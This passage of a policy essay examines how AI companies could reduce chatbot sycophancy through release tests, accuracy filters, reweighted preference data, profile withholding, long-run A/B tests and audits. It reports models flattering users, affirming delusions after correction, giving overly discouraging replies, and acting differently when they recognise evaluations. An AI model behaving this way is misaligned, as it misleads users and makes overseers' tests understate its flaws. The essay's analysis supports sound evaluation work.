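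Chatbot companies may be easier to sue than social media platforms in one respect, because their own models write the flattery. US law shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, so the lawyers in Los Angeles had to focus on features such as infinite scroll.

Proving that flattery caused an injury is hard. A transcript can show months of dangerous encouragement before a death, but someone who quit a job after a few approving messages would have to show that they would otherwise have stayed. Someone whose partner left after such messages may never see them. Lawsuits therefore give companies a strong reason to prevent the most serious harms and a much weaker one to stop the mild, frequent flattery that might improve retention.

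## Changing what companies measure and train on

Courts will mainly hear the most serious cases, so reducing milder flattery depends on what AI companies choose to test and reward. Several remedies cost little, but a profit-seeking company will abandon even an effective one if it drives away too many customers.

### Tests that can block a release

Before April 2025, the tests that could block an OpenAI release focused mostly on deliberate misuse of the model. OpenAI also tested for hallucinations (made-up facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat both problems as reasons to block a launch and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

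In August 2025, OpenAI reported significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy" with GPT-5. For an update that October, it added a test of emotional reliance, in which another model checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), but none of their headings includes the word "sycophancy". *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers ChatGPT's standard model, includes two sets of mental health tests. Flattery may affect some of these results, but outsiders need a separate score for it to tell whether one release flatters more than the last.

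OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment test before staff could use it internally. So the company is willing to make some behavior tests binding, though it doesn't say whether this one covers flattery.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A company needs to test for unwarranted criticism as well as flattery, or a model could pass by objecting to everything. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* therefore treats a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on user wellbeing as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5.

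Outside tests allow some comparison between companies. 404 Media describes an April 2026 study in which researchers at City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with signs of delusion. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded most safely and became more cautious as the chats went on, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did worst. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

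The rule for blocking a release matters as much as the test. Suppose a company blocks a new version only if it endorses wrong claims at least two percentage points more often than the previous one. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If five updates each raised the rate by 1.9 points, the rule would allow all of them, and the rate would rise by 9.5 points in total. A fixed ceiling on how often any version may endorse wrong claims would prevent this.

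The test also has to resemble the product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an outside audit, found large differences between models tested through the API and the same models tested in the chat interface. It also found that conversations with almost the same average score could develop very differently from turn to turn, so a low average could hide a chatbot that resists at first and later gives in.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that Anthropic's internal audits found this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic published little about how the awareness changed the model's behavior. If models flatter less when they recognize a test, release tests will understate how much they flatter users.

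These tests place little burden on a company until one of them blocks a version that users prefer. OpenAI released HH after good A/B results, when its only evidence against the version was its testers' impressions. A published ceiling on flattery would make a release like that harder, because outsiders could see that the company had broken its own rule.

### Using accuracy as a filter

In the earlier invented example of a weak business plan, the flattering answer scored 15 points lower than the honest one on the main reward signal but still had a higher total score.

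If the main signal measures accuracy, the company could discard any answer that scores more than ten points below the most accurate one, then use user ratings to choose among the rest. This would exclude the flattering answer, however much users liked it. The company could still use ratings to choose between a curt answer and a kind one that are equally accurate.

This works only if the company can score accuracy. It can test code by running it, but it has no answer key for whether someone should quit their job. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows another limit, using a formal model of a perfectly rational user. Forcing a sycophantic chatbot to be factual made the user less likely to spiral into false beliefs, but didn't eliminate the problem. A chatbot limited to facts can still choose which ones to mention, like the newspapers in Mullainathan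 and Shleifer's model, so the accuracy score would also have to penalize important omissions.

A company that sells coding help would probably keep the filter, since its customers notice broken software. For personal advice, the filter might lower user satisfaction more, since Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the accuracy-first model than with the standard one. Companies could reduce that loss by using user ratings to favor tactful wording.

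### Rebalancing the preference data

*From Preference Data to Personalization* proposes that companies recruit more representative raters to produce the preference data they train on, and that they check and reweight that data so it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction.

Who rates the answers seems to matter. In Chatbot Arena, users' preference for the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 percentage points on low-stakes questions to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. Among the crowdworkers who rated answers for the HH-RLHF dataset, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

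Training a model on more examples of mistaken users could teach it more flattery. Suppose that in 100 comparisons where the user is wrong, people choose the agreeing answer 62 times and the correcting answer 38 times. To cancel that preference, the company would have to give each choice of the correcting answer a weight of 62/38, or about 1.6. To remove flattery, it would have to use a higher weight, so that the training favors the correcting answer.

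The main work in reweighting votes is judging which claims are wrong, and the company only has to do it once for all users. But reweighting also means overruling customers' choices, and a company that wants to top LM Arena, the leaderboard that grew out of Chatbot Arena, has a reason to leave those votes as they are.

### Withholding the profile

A company could have a small model read each question before the main model sees the user's profile, and leave the profile out if the question seemed likely to need correction. The Meta researchers found that a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. If the small model caught 80% of the questions that needed correction, and leaving out the profile removed its whole effect, the increase would shrink to about 1.4 points.

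Withholding all personal information from a chatbot would be dangerous. For example, safe advice about painkillers depends on whether the user takes blood thinners. A better design would give the chatbot relevant facts and withhold the user's opinions, tastes and personality. Separating these is hard, because a job title can be useful context but can also lead the chatbot to defer to the user.

This remedy could pay for itself. At the list prices given earlier, GPT-6 Luna could read 300 questions of 200 tokens each for about 0.6 cents a month. Leaving out a 1,000-token profile for a tenth of those questions would save 6 cents on GPT-6 Sol, or 0.6 cents with perfect caching. The commercial risk is that users who like being remembered will find the answers impersonal. A company would be more likely to keep the remedy if the profile still shaped the wording.

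### Telling the model not to simply agree

Instructions are the fastest remedy, and OpenAI tried one on HH before restoring the older model. In a simulation that Georgia Tech researchers reported in October 2026, one instruction led to 73.8% fewer answers that validated delusions.

The effect may not last through a long conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen with simulated users. Telling the models to "be honest" on the fourth turn, or asking them to assess their own behavior, produced explicit disagreement. But once the user returned to the original claim, the models were affirming it again within a few turns.

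The models correctly criticized the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier agreement leads it back to agreeing, but hasn't tested this. The samples were small, and most of the experiments used only Haiku.

A company could repeat the instruction before every reply. A 50-token reminder would cost about 3 cents a month for 300 messages on GPT-6 Sol. The company could also ask a second copy of the model to check the user's claim without seeing the conversation. This would cost more, but it would use the ability Luthra found. Instructions are cheap and easy to change, so companies are likely to keep them, though a company can easily remove them if usage falls.

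### A test that lasts for months

Better training won't be enough if companies still choose which version to release based on user retention. A/B testing works like another round of training, because companies keep the changes that raise the metric. If a slightly more flattering version does better in each test, flattery can build up even though nobody rewarded it directly.

A long-run test would keep randomly assigned groups on different versions for months and compare how their decisions turned out as well as whether they renewed. Subscribers could be divided into four groups:

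| Group | Model | User profile |
|---|---|---|
| A | Current | Always used |
| B | Current | Withheld when a question calls for correction |
| C | Less sycophantic | Always used |
| D | Less sycophantic | Withheld when a question calls for correction |

The following sample sizes would give an 80% chance of detecting each difference between two groups:

| Outcome | How to measure it | Difference to detect | People needed per group |
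|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | Share still paying after six months | Monthly retention of 90.2% instead of 90% | 77,000 |
| Accuracy of decisions | Tasks with a known answer, such as choosing the cheaper of two loans | 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 |
| Regret | Asking, three months after advice, whether people would decide the same way again | 18% regretting it instead of 20% | 6,000 |
| Wellbeing | Surveys on mood, loneliness and time with other people | 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 |

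A one-month test would need about 350,000 people per group to detect the same difference in retention. A steady difference adds up over six months, so a test that long would need fewer people. If users tire of praise, the longer test would also show the advantage of praise shrinking or reversing.

The company would also want to know whether flattery brings in more renewals when the model has a profile, so it would compare the gap between A and C with the gap between B and D. This comparison needs twice as many people, so each group should have about 160,000 subscribers. The total of 640,000 is less than a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users. If only one person in ten answered the surveys, each group would still provide 16,000 replies.

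The company should also survey people who cancel. Otherwise, a version could appear to improve wellbeing because its unhappiest users had left. The company should choose its main outcomes in advance so it can't later pick whichever favors the version it wants to release. Even this design would miss most harm to partners and colleagues who never use the chatbot.

The ethical problem is smaller than in a study that deliberately gives people harmful advice, because Group A receives the product everyone already has. But the company would have to stop testing any version that caused serious harm.

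Others have run parts of such a test. Stray and colleagues ran a six-month experiment on social media feeds. Chai ran a 30-day test but didn't measure whether the app was good for its users. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial but paid the participants. No AI company has published a test that measures paid renewals together with the other three outcomes.

Profit-seeking companies have some reason to run longer tests, because short ones can mislead them about revenue. OpenAI's HH update won its A/B test, but the company withdrew it within days. Companies have less reason to measure users' regret, since a bad result would be embarrassing and might help someone sue.

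### Letting people choose flattery

Personality settings accommodate people who want different things from a chatbot. An adult who finds blunt criticism paralyzing may get more from a gentle chatbot, and imposing the same tone on everyone would be paternalistic. Settings also tend to retain customers who would otherwise leave, so companies will probably continue to offer these options.

The people most drawn to flattery can choose it, and some of them may be the people it harms most. Some isolated Reddit users said that affirmation helped them, so their choice wasn't necessarily a mistake. But they might not be able to tell comfort from bad advice.

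Companies can let users choose a model's tone without letting that choice affect which claims the model endorses. They could run the release tests under every setting and block any setting that made the model endorse wrong claims more often. If the default endorsed 80 wrong claims out of 1,000 and the warmest setting endorsed 120, the company would block the warmest setting. In Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's experiment, instructing a model to be warm reduced its accuracy less than training it to be warm, so companies may be able to meet this standard by using instructions to set the tone.

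Settings also show the company what users prefer. If it used a preference for warmth to decide which users to agree with, it would be using the setting to target flattery. A company could prevent this by using the setting only for style and keeping it out of training.

### Showing auditors the A/B tests

An outside auditor can test a finished chatbot but can't see why the company chose that version. To learn why, the auditor needs the A/B test results, including those for rejected versions. With HH, an auditor could have compared the rise in return visits with the testers' warnings before the model was released.

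Companies run many tests and could give auditors only the favorable ones. It would be better if they registered each test before it started, with its planned length and the metrics that would decide the release, so that auditors could check whether the criteria had changed after the results came in. Totals for each test group would show whether people returned more often, but auditors would need a sample of conversations, shared with users' consent and with their identities removed, to tell whether the chatbot had flattered them. The audit in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* suggests that auditors should also test the chat interface with its memory and standing instructions in place.

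Access wouldn't make a company less sycophantic unless someone acted on the findings. It could also discourage research, because a company that never measures regret has nothing damaging to hand over, so auditors would need the power to require certain measurements. Few companies would volunteer for this, since test results can reveal product plans to rivals and provide evidence for lawsuits. Adam's Law will require independent audits in California, but they concern its protections for children.

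### The missing number

No AI company has published how much use or revenue it lost by reducing sycophancy. OpenAI may have the data to estimate this, since its A/B tests track usage patterns. Turley's complaint that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users suggests that OpenAI saw a loss, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in too many ways to attribute that to reduced flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment can't be used to estimate the loss either, because they didn't test a version less flattering than the standard one.

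The size of this number matters. With a monthly margin of $10, a fall in monthly retention from 90.2% to 90% would cost about $2 per subscriber over the time they stay, or about $20 million for a company with ten million subscribers. A fall from 92% to 90% would cost the same company $250 million. A large AI company might accept the first loss to avoid another episode like HH, but managers would find the second much harder to defend to shareholders.
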